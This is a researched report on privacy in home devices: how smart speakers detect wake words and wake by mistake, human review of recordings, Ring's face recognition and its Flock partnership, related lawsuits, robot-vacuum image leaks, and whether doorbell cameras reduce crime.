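The microphones have to stay on, or the speaker could not respond to its wake word. What matters for privacy is when sound leaves the house. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, broke into the software of a first-generation Echo and decrypted its traffic with Amazon, which let them follow each step:

1. A small program on the speaker compares incoming sound with the wake word and gives the match a score between 0 and 1.
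2. If the score is below 0.57, the speaker sends nothing. The threshold drops to 0.43 while the speaker is playing music or making a call.
3. If the score is higher, a light comes on and the speaker starts sending audio to Amazon, beginning about half a second before the wake word. It can do this because it keeps the last moments of sound in a short buffer, which it constantly overwrites.
4. A more powerful program on Amazon's servers checks for the wake word again. If it finds none, it orders the speaker to stop, and the light goes off after a second or two.
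5. If it finds the wake word, the servers transcribe the request and send back a spoken answer.

Amazon added the check on its servers in 2017 because the speaker's own processor is too weak to run an accurate program. Google, Apple and Microsoft used similar checks. To stop Amazon's own television advertisements from waking it, each Echo also stores 50 acoustic fingerprints, mostly of current advertisements, and ignores sounds that match. Schönherr and colleagues found that the Echo reports these matches to Amazon, which could in principle use them to work out what a household watches, but they did not find that Amazon does so.

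In the tests, almost every model sent audio only while its light was on, contrary to the common suspicion that speakers send everything they pick up. The exception was a speaker by the Chinese company Xiaomi, which seemed to upload unclear sounds with the light off so that its servers could decide whether they were the wake word. But *PowerCut and Obfuscator* (2018) points out that an attacker who gains control of a speaker's software can turn the speaker into a listening device.

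Uploaded recordings go into the customer's history. In 2020 Amazon and Google customers could have their recordings deleted automatically after 3 or 18 months. Apple kept Siri recordings for up to two years under a random identifier and was the only one of the four big American makers that would not give customers a copy.

### How often speakers wake by mistake

For *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of television to smart speakers from Amazon, Google, Apple and Microsoft. On average, the speakers activated by mistake 0.95 times an hour, so a household that watches three hours of television a day could expect about three false activations. On some models, a tenth of the false activations lasted ten seconds or longer. Newspapers had reported "up to 19 times a day" from preliminary results, which the team replaced after improving its analysis.

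Schönherr and colleagues tested more speakers on a wider range of speech, including news broadcasts, audiobooks and recordings of dinner parties. They put the speakers a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof room and used light sensors to register when one woke. They played each day of audio twice, replayed every suspicious moment ten times, and discarded cases where someone had really said the wake word or a relative of it, such as "Alexander". These are the results for 312 hours of English audio:

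| Wake word | False activations | Roughly one every |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana (Microsoft) | 198 | 1.6 hours |
| Alexa | 100 | 3 hours |
| Computer (Amazon) | 80 | 4 hours |
| Amazon | 67 | 5 hours |
| Echo (Amazon) | 43 | 7 hours |
| OK Google | 23 | 14 hours |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 35 hours |

Most mistaken activations were ordinary mishearings, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "OK, cool" for "OK Google", although a car horn in *The Simpsons* also woke Alexa. The server check caught about half of these for most wake words and nearly all of them for Cortana. When it missed one, the speaker could easily upload ten seconds or more. For "Alexa", that works out to about one longer recording per six hours of speech.

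These figures probably overstate how often smart speakers activate by mistake in a living room, where people are not talking all day within a metre of the device. The dinner parties in the test are the closest to household conversation. In 24 hours of them, "Alexa" produced one false activation and "OK Google" seven. In 24 hours of people reading *The Wall Street Journal* aloud, which involves far more words per hour, "Alexa" produced 22.

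A maker could reduce false activations by raising the threshold, but its speakers would miss more genuine requests. Owners notice missed requests but may never notice a false activation, so companies have a commercial reason to err on the side of recording. In April 2020 Google began letting owners adjust the sensitivity.

Both studies used speakers that are now several generations old. Amazon (2026) says the chip in its latest Echo Dot improves speech detection and filters out background noise better, but that is not a measure of how often the new model wakes by mistake. Apple began letting people say "Siri" without the "Hey" in 2023, and shorter phrases are usually easier to confuse with other words.

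In the worst known false activation, an Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple talking about hardwood floors in 2018 and sent the recording to one of the husband's employees. According to Amazon, the Echo mistook a word for "Alexa" and then misheard other parts of the conversation as a request to send a message, a contact's name and the word "right", which it took as confirmation. The couple had not heard Alexa's questions. A chain of four errors is very rare, but Amazon had sold over 100 million devices with Alexa by 2019, and rare errors happen fairly often at that scale.

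### The people who listened

To improve speech recognition, companies need recordings that people have transcribed correctly. Human review is especially important for false activations, because someone usually has to listen to a recording to tell that the device should not have made it. Reducing false activations therefore exposes some of the conversations they capture to reviewers.

Few smart speaker owners knew that people listened to their recordings until Bloomberg reported in April 2019 that Amazon employed thousands of people around the world to review Alexa audio. Some reviewed as many as 1,000 clips in a shift and shared amusing ones in an internal chat room. Two workers in Romania believed they had heard a sexual assault, and said Amazon had told them it was not the company's job to interfere. The reviewers did not see customers' full names or addresses, but the recordings came with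 an account number, a first name and the device's serial number.

In July the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor. It judged that 153 of them had started without the wake word and could identify some of the speakers from what they said. Two weeks later a contractor for Apple told *The Guardian* that people checking Siri's responses regularly heard medical appointments, drug deals and couples having sex.

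| Company | How much people reviewed, according to the company | First response | Rule it then adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | An extremely small sample | Added a setting to refuse human review | Staff may review recordings unless the customer refuses |
| Google | About 0.2% of recordings | Paused the work | Staff review recordings only from customers who agree to have them saved |
| Apple | Less than 1% of daily requests | Suspended the work and apologised | Only Apple employees listen, and only if the customer opts in |

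As with Microsoft's Recall, the default setting determines whose recordings the companies can use, and Amazon kept the default that gave it the most recordings. All three companies changed their practices within months because of press reports, before any court or legislature required them to. This again fits Henwood's account better than Bosworth's "social learning", since owners had used these speakers for years without learning about the reviewers and would not have found out by using them longer.

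Contextual integrity helps explain why people minded human reviewers so much, even though most reviewers were strangers in another country. Someone who asks Alexa for the weather expects a machine, not a person, to receive the request. Chatbot users seem to react the same way, since they would pay more to avoid human review than to avoid having a model trained on their conversations.

### Penalties, settlements and a withdrawn choice

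In May 2023 the FTC and the US Justice Department accused Amazon of breaking the federal law on children's online privacy. According to the complaint, Amazon kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and even then it sometimes kept the written transcripts. The FTC thought Amazon kept the recordings because children pronounce words differently from adults, which made the recordings valuable for training Alexa to understand them. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million, to delete inactive child accounts and some recordings, and not to train on the data it had to delete.

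Owners of Apple and Google devices sued over false activations. Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a settlement that became public in January 2025, and Google agreed to pay $68 million a year later. Both companies denied wrongdoing. A federal judge in Seattle ruled in July 2025 that Alexa users could sue Amazon together as a nationwide class.

Apple's customers could claim up to $20 per device if they swore that Siri had come on by accident during a private conversation. Many people with a valid claim could not honestly have sworn to this, because they never knew it had happened. A false activation leaves at most a brief light and an entry in a history that few people read, so it is harder to notice than a bad credit card charge.

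Some of the plaintiffs suspected that Apple had used what Siri overheard to choose advertisements for them, which Apple denied. The lawsuits ended without a trial, so no court decided whether it had. The evidence is better for requests that people make on purpose. *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei et al., 2026) cites earlier research which found that Amazon learns people's interests from how they use their speakers and targets advertisements accordingly.

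Amazon also withdrew a privacy protection. Owners of a few Echo models in the United States had been able to have the speaker transcribe their speech itself and send Amazon only the text. In March 2025 Amazon told them that this option would end on March 28, because Alexa's new generative AI features needed the processing power of its servers. They could still tell Amazon not to save their recordings. Amazon said that fewer than 0.03 percent of customers had used the option, but it worked only on those models and only in English, and it was off by default, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people would rather keep their recordings at home.

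Smart speakers moved data off the device when the assistant became more capable, whereas the iPhone and Recall kept data on the device or moved it there after people complained. Too few people used the speakers' on-device option to cause much protest.

### Why ownership stopped at a third

Edison Research, which surveys American media habits, has published the longest regular series on smart speakers. It covers people aged 12 and over and comes from surveys early in each year:

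| Year | Own a smart speaker |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% |
| 2018 | 18% |
| 2019 | 23% |
| 2020 | 27% |
| 2021 | 33% |
| 2022 | 35% |
| 2023 | 36% |

Pew's surveys agree well with these figures. A quarter of American adults had a smart speaker in June 2019, and Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that 35 percent did. Smartphone ownership was also 35 percent in May 2011, but it was 56 percent two years later. Smart speaker ownership appears to have stayed near 35 percent since 2022.

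The timing does not favour the idea that distrust after the 2019 scandal stalled the growth in smart speaker ownership. Edison's 2019 survey took place before Bloomberg's report, and ownership rose by another ten points over the next two years. Growth stopped in 2022, when there was no comparable scandal. The pandemic may have hidden an effect, since people stuck at home bought a lot of gadgets in 2020.

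Distrust could also have limited ownership by lowering the level at which growth stopped. If a quarter of adults would never have put a live microphone in their kitchen, for example, their distrust would not have caused a sudden drop in sales, because they were never going to buy a speaker. Detecting this effect requires asking people without speakers why they don't own one.

*Alexa, Are You Listening?* (Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub, 2018) draws on interviews with 17 smart speaker owners and 17 people who had chosen not to own one. Some of the non-owners saw no use for a speaker, and others did not trust the companies. The owners had few privacy concerns, but several had resigned themselves to losing some privacy in return for convenience. The sample is too small to show how common each reason is. The reasons are also hard to separate, because someone who has no use for a speaker has no reason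 to accept even a small risk from it. Large shares of Americans who avoid chatbots also cite both lack of interest and concern about their data.

Smart speakers seem to have been limited more by a lack of uses than by distrust. In December 2021 Bloomberg described internal Amazon documents showing that, in some years, 15 to 25 percent of new Alexa users had stopped using it by their second week. Most customers used Alexa only to play music, set timers and switch on lights. Amazon's planners thought the market had passed its growth phase and expected it to grow by little more than 1 percent a year. Alexa's users had already bought a speaker and set it up, so distrust had not kept them away. They had found little for it to do, and a phone could do most of it.

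Saturation, the idea that everyone who wants a speaker has one, mostly restates the facts rather than explaining them. Price probably did not matter much, because Amazon often sold its small speakers for well under $50. Most likely, the speakers' limited usefulness restricted how many people bought one, and distrust reduced that number somewhat.

Smart speakers may be a poor fit for the smartphone analogy. Nobody needs one for work or banking, so people who dislike them can do without, and about two-thirds of adults do. Even among owners, 54 percent were at least somewhat concerned about how much data their speaker collected, according to Pew's 2019 survey. Still, the speakers partly support Amy Webb's view that people buy for convenience, since sales grew quickly while the uses were new and stopped growing once buyers had tried them.

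### Learning what the devices send

Khatun and colleagues studied how owners of smart devices react when they see where the devices send data. They used expectation-confirmation theory, which holds that people keep using a product when it turns out as they expected. In a field study, 35 people installed a free program that monitors the traffic of smart devices on a home network. Before seeing the program's report, 15 of them disagreed that their devices kept their best interests in mind when handling their data, and 11 agreed. After at least five minutes with the report, 28 agreed that most of their expectations had been confirmed.

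At least 8 of the 15 distrustful people agreed that their expectations had been confirmed, since only 7 people did not agree. Some of the 8 had presumably expected their devices to behave badly. Across the group, people who thought the benefits of their devices outweighed the risks were more likely to want to keep using them and marked fewer connections for blocking.

The researchers then ran an online experiment with 132 owners of smart speakers, televisions or cameras. They showed each owner a made-up report about their own device and explained afterwards that it was not real. Some reports showed the device uploading 90 kilobytes to advertising companies, and others showed 1.2 megabytes, about 13 times as much. Yet 60 percent of the people who saw the higher figure and 58 percent of those who saw the lower one said the report matched their expectations. On average, the two groups did not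 differ significantly in how satisfied they were, how worried they were about data collection or whether they meant to keep the device.

The written answers help explain why. Fifteen people, 11 of whom had seen the higher figure, regarded this kind of data sharing as normal or unavoidable. One wrote that smart devices "are using and abusing our data", and that this was what they had expected. Another 20 were relieved that the device sent less than they had feared. Distrust was somewhat more common among people who saw the higher figure (12 against 7). A company can meet low expectations without earning any trust. This is close to Diamantis's worry that people judge new practices against what they have already had to accept.

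Both samples were small. The 35 field participants had gone looking for a tool to monitor their devices, and another 117 dropped out before the final survey, so those who remained are not typical owners. The experiment combined speakers with other devices, and it asked people what they would block but did not test whether they would do it. In the experiment, people who already worried about data collection were the most willing to block connections, regardless of how satisfied they were.

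The design of a voice assistant can also reduce worry without reducing the risk. The University of Kansas's *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* describes a survey of 277 users by Andrew Chen and his colleagues. Users who found an assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to give it up. The humanlike qualities lowered perceived risk mainly through enjoyment, not directly, and the effect became stronger as people grew more comfortable. Chen told the university that people who like an assistant's voice tend to "forget about the security risk".

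The survey did not randomly assign some people a friendlier voice, so the causation could run the other way. People who worry less about privacy may enjoy talking to Alexa more and be more likely to think of it as a person. But if Chen is right, a fall in concern after companies introduce more natural voices would be weak evidence for the smartphone analogy, because only the voice would have changed and the recordings would still go to the same servers.

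### Alexa+ and Gemini for Home

Amazon and Google have since rebuilt their assistants on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Amazon announced its version, Alexa+, in February 2025. Owners can hold a conversation with it without repeating the wake word before each reply, and it can carry out tasks such as booking a table. Google began moving its speakers from Google Assistant to Gemini for Home in October 2025, starting with volunteers in the United States. If a lack of uses held speakers back, these assistants are the best test so far of whether adding more will restart growth.

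Amazon has made Alexa+ easy to get. It is free for all members of Prime, Amazon's subscription service (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). It also comes with every Fire TV device in the United States, whether or not the owner subscribes, and people there talk to it nearly twice as much as before (Rijo, 2026, *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+*). It arrived in Japan on 29 October 2026, free at first and later 3,000 yen a month for people without Prime (ケータイ Watch, 2026, *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料*).

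In October 2026 Amazon wrote that "hundreds of millions" of customers were using its new Alexa experiences and talking to Alexa two to three times more. The customer figure must include more than speakers in American homes, because the 35 percent of American adults with a smart speaker number fewer than 100 million. Alexa also runs on televisions, phones, tablets, the web and Amazon's shopping site. The shopping assistant alone had more than 400 million users in a year, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon has not explained how much the two figures overlap.

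The increase in conversation is more interesting because it suggests that people who already had Alexa have found more uses for it. But Amazon does not say which customers it compared, and the most enthusiastic customers tend to try a new assistant first. The increase is also not evidence about people who never bought a speaker. Pew's 35 percent dates from February 2026, the month Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States, so it is too early to show an effect.

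A conversation with Alexa gives Amazon more personal information than a request for a timer does. Someone who used to ask Alexa for the weather may now ask about a medical symptom or an argument. The recording may also include other people talking in the room, such as guests.

Amazon has also put a camera in one of its speakers. The Echo Studio with Home Camera costs $249.99, $30 more than the version without a camera. Its owner can hold a cereal box up to the camera to reorder it, or check on the room from a phone. Amazon has sold Alexa devices with screens and cameras since 2017. When it announced the speaker, it also advertised its new bedside clock as camera-free, which suggests that it expects people not to want a camera in the bedroom.

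### OpenAI's reported speaker

OpenAI is also working on a speaker, according to several news reports, but it has not announced one, and everything known about the design comes from unnamed sources. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) relayed a February 2026 report by The Information that the company's first device would be a speaker with a built-in camera. Jony Ive, Apple's former chief designer, is working with OpenAI on the speaker, which would learn about its users and their surroundings.

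*OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026) recounts further details that Bloomberg reported in July. The device would have no screen and would run on a battery so that people could carry it from room to room. It would use its camera, other sensors and personal information such as the owner's emails to anticipate what the owner needs. It might also have moving parts to make it seem alive. If Chen's findings hold, that would make owners enjoy it more and worry about it less. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Redefine Smart Speakers With First AI Device* (2026) described it as doughnut-shaped, about the size of a hockey puck, and priced between $300 and $400. TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) also attributed those details to Bloomberg, so the articles do not independently confirm them.

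OpenAI reportedly planned to show the device in 2026 and sell it in 2027, but the dates could slip. Apple has accused the company of stealing trade secrets and is asking a court for an injunction against its hardware business.

Tony Fadell, who helped create the iPod and the iPhone at Apple, thinks OpenAI would want to build a speaker, even though ChatGPT already runs on phones, because it needs information about its users' surroundings. He says in *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device* (Edwards, 2026) that Apple's privacy rules keep OpenAI from getting enough of this information from the iPhone, and that a separate device with its own microphones and cameras would "get around all the restrictions". This is Fadell's opinion, and he did not claim to know OpenAI's plans. He also exaggerates a little, because ChatGPT can use an iPhone's microphone, camera and location if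 the owner agrees. Apple only prevents apps from watching and listening all day in the background.

If Fadell is right, the smartphone is an odd precedent for such a speaker. Apple and Google made other companies' apps ask for permission on phones, but OpenAI would both write the rules and collect the data on its own device. The reported price is three to four times the $99.99 Amazon charges for its new Echo Dot, so buyers would have to want the device much more than most people have wanted a smart speaker.

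## Doorbell cameras and other cameras in the home

A doorbell camera films whoever comes to the door and sends the video to its owner's phone. Pew found in 2026 that 18 percent of American adults have one, about half the share who have a smart speaker. The best-known brand is Ring, which Amazon bought in 2018. In February 2026 a Ring advertisement caused an outcry, and four days later Ring dropped a plan to connect its service with a police contractor. It kept the feature it had advertised. Amazon does not publish figures that would show whether customers left.

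### Search Party and Familiar Faces

When someone posts a photograph of a missing dog in Ring's app, the Search Party feature uses AI to search recordings from nearby outdoor cameras for dogs that look like it. Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party* explains that if the software finds a possible match, the camera's owner receives the photograph and the clip and decides whether to share them. The search ends after a few hours unless the person who lost the dog is still looking. Search Party uses saved videos, so it can't search cameras without a subscription, but people without a camera can start a search.

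The feature also covers wildfires. When Watch Duty, a non-profit that tracks them, reports a fire nearby, subscribers' cameras look for smoke and flames. Owners can send Watch Duty still pictures at regular intervals, which it may put on a public map. Owners must agree to this for each fire, and the sharing stops after 24 hours unless they extend it.

Familiar Faces is a Ring feature that recognises people. Ring's *Introducing Familiar Faces* (2025) announced that owners could name up to 50 people and get alerts such as "Mom at Front Door". Owners can also turn off alerts for people who come and go all day.

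| | Search Party | Familiar Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for | A reported dog, or signs of fire | Faces the owner's cameras have seen before |
| Searches | Many neighbours' cameras | One owner's cameras |
| Default | On | Off |
| Available in | United States | United States and Canada, except Illinois, Texas, Portland (Oregon) and Quebec |

Engadget's *Here's how to disable Ring's creepy Search Party feature* confirms that owners have to turn Search Party off themselves. Owners who never open the settings therefore take part whether or not they approve. Consumer Reports warns that some of Ring's sharing features are on by default, which owners might not realise.

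Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers, called a faceprint, that is similar for different pictures of the same person. It compares a new faceprint with the stored ones and shows the person's name if one is close enough. The software has to make a faceprint before it can check for a match, so an owner who turns on Familiar Faces to recognise four relatives also has it measure the face of everyone else who comes close to the camera.

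The software adds people it does not recognise to the owner's library as "New Faces". According to Ring's help page *Familiar Faces*, the company deletes a New Face if the camera does not recognise the person again within 30 days. A postal worker who calls every week would never reach that limit. The owner can delete a profile by hand, but the camera creates another the next time the person appears.

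The software works at up to 13 feet on Ring's sharpest cameras and at around 6 feet on older ones. Someone across the street is probably out of range, but couriers, guests and neighbours who share a hallway are within it.

Face recognition software also makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly matches a stranger to any one stored face once in 1,000 comparisons. With 50 people in the library, the chance that it identifies a stranger as one of them is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. The rate is invented, but at any error rate the risk grows with the size of the library. Ring advises owners to keep alerts on for everyone in case of misidentification, which means giving up one of the benefits it advertises.

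Before Ring launched Familiar Faces, EFF asked whether it would seek consent from anyone except the camera's owner. Ring (2025) replied in writing that customers are expected to follow the law and that the app reminds them they may need consent. Ring processes the faceprints on its servers and said it does not use them to train its models. The feature does not work with Ring's end-to-end encryption, which lets only the owner's devices decrypt the video. EFF also asked Ring to promise that Familiar Faces would always be off by default, but Ring said only that customers control whether to turn it on.

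The feature began on Ring's 2K and 4K cameras in the United States and now also runs in Canada and on thirteen lower-resolution models. Blink, Amazon's cheaper camera brand, has a version called Known Faces with the same limit of 50 profiles, according to Blink's *AI Feature*.

### The Super Bowl advertisement

Ring's relations with the police were controversial long before 2026. In 2022 Amazon told Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts that it had given footage to police without the owner's consent 11 times that year, in what it considered emergencies. In January 2024 Ring stopped letting police ask for footage through its app. It brought such requests back in 2025 as Community Requests, which owners can ignore. That October it announced a plan to connect Community Requests with Flock Safety, whose cameras read licence plates for police departments, businesses and neighbourhoods.

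On 8 February 2026, Ring advertised its Search Party feature during the Super Bowl, which nearly 125 million people watched. In the advert, a family found its dog through a network of neighbours' cameras, and Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, invited viewers to "be a hero in your neighborhood". 404 Media's *With Ring, American Consumers Built a Surveillance Dragnet* called the feature "horrifyingly dystopian". Viewers asked on social media whether Ring could track people the same way, and some said they would turn it off.

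The EFF pointed out that Ring already had face recognition and could combine it with neighbourhood searches. Ring spokesperson Emma Daniels replied that Search Party could not process human biometrics and that she knew of no plans to build such a feature, though the company does not comment on future products (Janjevic, 2026, *Ring cuts surveillance firm ties amid Super bowl ad outcry*).

On Thursday 12 February, Ring (2026) announced that it and Flock had jointly cancelled the connection because it "would require significantly more time and resources than anticipated". The connection had never operated, so Flock had received no videos from Ring's customers. Associated Press' *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026) noted that Search Party was unrelated to Flock and that Ring did not mention the advertisement.

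Flock Safety's *An Update on Ring Partnership* (2026) gave a somewhat different reason, attributing the decision to months of discussion with customers, public officials and community groups about accountability and lawful use. A lack of engineers and a lack of public support could both have contributed. But a review of a project announced four months earlier is unlikely to have ended in those four days by coincidence, and the outcry very probably at least hastened the decision. The next day, Senator Markey's office (2026) treated the outcry as a cause of the decision.

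The cancellation only partly fits Henwood's view that alarm can prevent harm. Ring gave up a connection that no customer had used, and kept Search Party and Familiar Faces. The critics' main fear, a search for a person across many households' cameras, has not come true. Ring had told EFF that it could not find every camera that had detected a particular face. Whether it builds that ability depends on Ring and the law, and people getting used to the dog search would not prevent it.

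### The cities that dropped Flock

*Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) reported in March that at least 30 cities had cancelled their contracts with Flock since the beginning of 2025. The count starts more than a year before the advertisement, so it includes cities that were not following Ring, although the headline suggests they were. Santa Cruz, California, for example, had voted to leave in January 2026. The 30 cities are about 0.6 percent of the more than 5,000 where Flock works.

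Some of these cities had a more specific complaint than the viewers of the advertisement. Flock told Santa Cruz that its system had allowed police outside California to search the city's data, in breach of state law. In terms of contextual integrity, the information had reached recipients excluded by the city's rules. In response, Flock cut off national searches for Californian agencies and blocked searches related to immigration. Santa Cruz left anyway, and its eight cameras are no longer in use.

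The mayor of Flagstaff, Arizona, said she had had high hopes for the technology but that "community outrage" made it impossible to continue. Flock says cities that remove its cameras do themselves a disservice, since it can adapt the system to local law. Windsor, Connecticut, also ended its contract but agreed that the cameras had produced useful information for investigations.

These decisions are a clearer case of refusal than anything in the history of smart speakers. A city council can vote on whether to use Flock's cameras, but people who dislike a neighbour's doorbell camera can't vote on it.

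### Whether Ring's customers left

Siminoff called the reaction a misunderstanding and told Fortune he was not sure how far it had spread beyond social media. His doubt is reasonable, because people who post about an advertisement are a small and unusual part of its audience. Kenney (2026) wrote in June, in *Why Are People Getting Rid Of Their Ring Doorbell Cameras?*, that users were starting to remove their cameras. But some owners remove their cameras every month, and without a count nobody can tell whether removals increased.

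Amazon does not report Ring's sales, returns or subscriptions separately, so the data needed to settle the question are not public. Pew's 18 percent is a single figure and would help only alongside a comparable one from a later date.

Sales would also be a rather insensitive measure, because someone who has bought and installed a doorbell has a good reason to keep it, while turning off Search Party takes only a minute. If Siminoff is right that the protest was mostly online noise, the share of owners who turned off the feature in February should be tiny. Ring must know that number but has not published it.

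### The staff who watched

Ring's customers already had reason to distrust its staff. In May 2023, the FTC accused Ring of giving its employees and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine access to every customer's videos until 2017, whether or not they needed it. One employee watched thousands of videos from the cameras of at least 81 women over several months, choosing cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". When a colleague reported him, her supervisor at first told her it was normal for an engineer to look at so many accounts.

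The FTC also said weak security had let hackers break into the accounts of about 55,000 American customers. Some hackers used the cameras' speakers to insult or threaten people, including children. Ring disagreed with the allegations and said it had dealt with the problems years earlier, but it agreed to pay $5.8 million and delete material derived from the videos that staff should not have viewed.

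The payment was for refunds, though Dataconomy (2025) calls it a fine. In 2024 the FTC sent about $5.6 million to 117,000 customers, or roughly $48 each. Guests and children in the videos got nothing unless they were also customers.

This case involved deliberate spying by a person inside the company, unlike most of the fears about smart speakers. What happened was worse than what people had feared.

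### The lawsuits over faceprints

In June 2026 a class action, *Sigwalt v. Amazon*, accused Amazon of collecting passers-by's faceprints without their consent through Ring's Familiar Faces feature (Levine, 2026, *Amazon Ring 'Familiar Faces' Facial Recognition Class Action*). In September, Amazon and Ring asked the court to dismiss the case. They argue that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed the plaintiffs' own faces, and that they cannot use broader state laws to create rights over biometric data that legislators did not grant (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*).

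The first argument identifies a real gap in the plaintiffs' case, but almost any bystander would have the same problem. A person walking up to a door cannot see whether Familiar Faces is on. Ring says it cannot trace a face across its cameras, so it could not easily tell that person where it had scanned them. Unless a court lets the plaintiffs demand records from camera owners or from Ring, even a person whose face is in hundreds of libraries might be unable to prove it.

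Google faces similar claims over its Nest cameras and doorbells. Three suits, the first by Virginia residents, reached a federal court in California in June and July 2026. On 4 September, Judge Edward Davila combined them as *In re Nest Privacy Litigation* and gave the plaintiffs until 19 October to file a single complaint, according to *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* (Levine, 2026). At the start of October, there was no settlement or certified class, and no court had found Google liable.

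The plaintiffs allege that Nest's familiar face detection scans everyone in view, including children, and keeps images of unfamiliar people for a period Google does not disclose. Google's *Familiar face detection* confirms that the camera saves snapshots of the faces it recognises, and that every member of the home can open the library.

The complaint also relies on Google's decision not to offer the feature in Illinois, which Google's *Troubleshoot familiar face detection* confirms. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting a faceprint and lets individuals sue for damages if a company doesn't. The plaintiffs take Google's decision as a sign that it knows the practice is legally risky. Google could fairly answer that following a strict law in one state does not show that it broke a different law elsewhere.

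Still, Illinois is good evidence that a law can protect visitors. Amazon and Google withheld the feature there instead of collecting visitors' consent, which would have been awkward at a front door. As a result, a courier in Chicago has a protection that a courier in Los Angeles may have to go to court to get. ITIF would see a drawback for owners in Illinois, who cannot have the feature even if every regular visitor would agree to it.

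### Robot vacuums

Cameras inside the home mostly record the household and its guests. Many robot vacuums use one to avoid cables, shoes and pet mess. As with speech recognition, training the software takes thousands of real examples labelled by people, in this case pictures from inside homes.

In December 2022, MIT Technology Review published an investigation into how pictures taken inside homes had leaked. It had obtained 15 screenshots that test versions of a Roomba vacuum took in 2020, including one of a woman sitting on a toilet and another of a child lying on a hallway floor. The maker, iRobot, had sent the footage to Scale AI, a company that hires workers to label data, and some of Scale AI's workers in Venezuela had posted the images in private online groups.

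iRobot replied that the images came from modified development robots and not from anything it sold. The testers were employees and paid volunteers who had agreed in writing to send in video, and the robots carried a green sticker warning of the recording. It said it would stop working with the supplier that had leaked the images. Some testers later told the magazine that they had not understood that people would look at the footage.

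The people affected were therefore not ordinary Roomba owners, and this case did not show that vacuums sold in shops leak such pictures. But the testers had received more warning than most customers get, and some still did not expect people to review the images. Housemates and visiting children depended on the tester to explain the arrangement.

Robot vacuums sold in shops have also had security problems. In May 2024 hackers took over several Ecovacs vacuums in American homes and shouted racist abuse through the speakers. That October the Australian broadcaster ABC, working with a security researcher, showed that an outsider could watch through the camera of the same model.

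iRobot went bankrupt in December 2025, but the leak is an unlikely cause. Cheaper Chinese competitors, many of whose vacuums also have cameras, had been taking its customers, and Amazon had abandoned a plan to buy the company. People evidently kept buying vacuums that can see.

### Fridges, televisions and Apple's new cameras

Appliance makers now market some of their products as companions. Samsung used the slogan "Your Companion to AI Living" at CES in January 2026, where it showed a fridge whose internal camera identifies food with help from Google's Gemini. Pictures of the inside of a fridge are less revealing than pictures of a bathroom, but they can still suggest an illness or a drinking habit. In late 2025 Samsung also began showing advertisements on the screens of fridges that American customers had already bought. Connected appliances can change after they are sold, which critics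 of camera phones in 2003 hardly had to consider.

In October 2026 Apple announced its first collection of home accessories, made with LG and Schneider Electric. The collection includes a doorbell, a floodlight camera, an outdoor camera and an indoor camera, all made by LG. All four recognise "familiar faces", as well as pets, vehicles and packages. Apple said sales would start in December, with some products following in early 2027.

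Apple's approach differs from Ring's in who can see the data. The cameras need a hub in the home, such as a HomePod speaker, and Apple says it encrypts the data so that neither Apple nor LG can read them. This would have prevented the kind of spying the FTC found at Ring, but the owner can still have the camera recognise visitors without asking them.

The indoor camera tilts downwards and stops monitoring when the first member of the household comes home. This movement lets people in the room see whether the camera is monitoring them, as raising a phone does.

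Apple's new smart display, HomeView, is stricter. It recognises up to six people, each of whom needs a registered personal device that is on the home's Wi-Fi and was recently unlocked (Miller, 2026, *Here's how HomeView's facial recognition works*). A guest without one gets no profile. This suits a display that shows people their own calendars, but it wouldn't work for a doorbell meant to identify people who don't live there.

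The writer John Gruber thinks Apple's partnership with LG is awkward because few products require more trust than a home camera or lock. *Apple Home Collection* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him on a recent scandal over LG televisions that listened to the room even on standby. A customer may trust Apple's encryption and still hesitate over a camera with LG hardware inside.

### What owners gain

A doorbell camera has everyday benefits for its owner whether or not it reduces crime. The owner can tell a courier where to leave a parcel, ignore a salesman, or check that a child has come home from school. For someone who has trouble walking, talking to a visitor without getting up can matter a great deal.

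The evidence that doorbell cameras reduce crime is weaker than the marketing implies. Ring used to say that burglaries fell by 55 percent in Wilshire Park, Los Angeles, after it gave doorbells to about a tenth of the homes there in 2015. MIT Technology Review found in 2018 that the area had more burglaries in 2017 than in any of the previous seven years.

Such claims are unreliable because they rest on small numbers. In a neighbourhood of a few hundred homes, a decrease from 11 burglaries to 5 would be a 55 percent drop. If the true rate had not changed, so that each of the 16 burglaries was equally likely to happen in either period, a drop at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

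Footage can help police after a crime, but few police forces have measured how often it does. In 2020 NBC News asked 40 forces that had partnerships with Ring about the results. Thirteen said that Ring footage had led to no arrests, thirteen confirmed at least some, and most of the rest did not know. There is better research on public security cameras. A 2019 review of 40 years of studies, led by the criminologist Eric Piza, found that crime fell by about 13 percent in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them, and that the effect was largest in car parks. Those systems often had staff watching the screens, so a doorbell camera may well reduce crime less.

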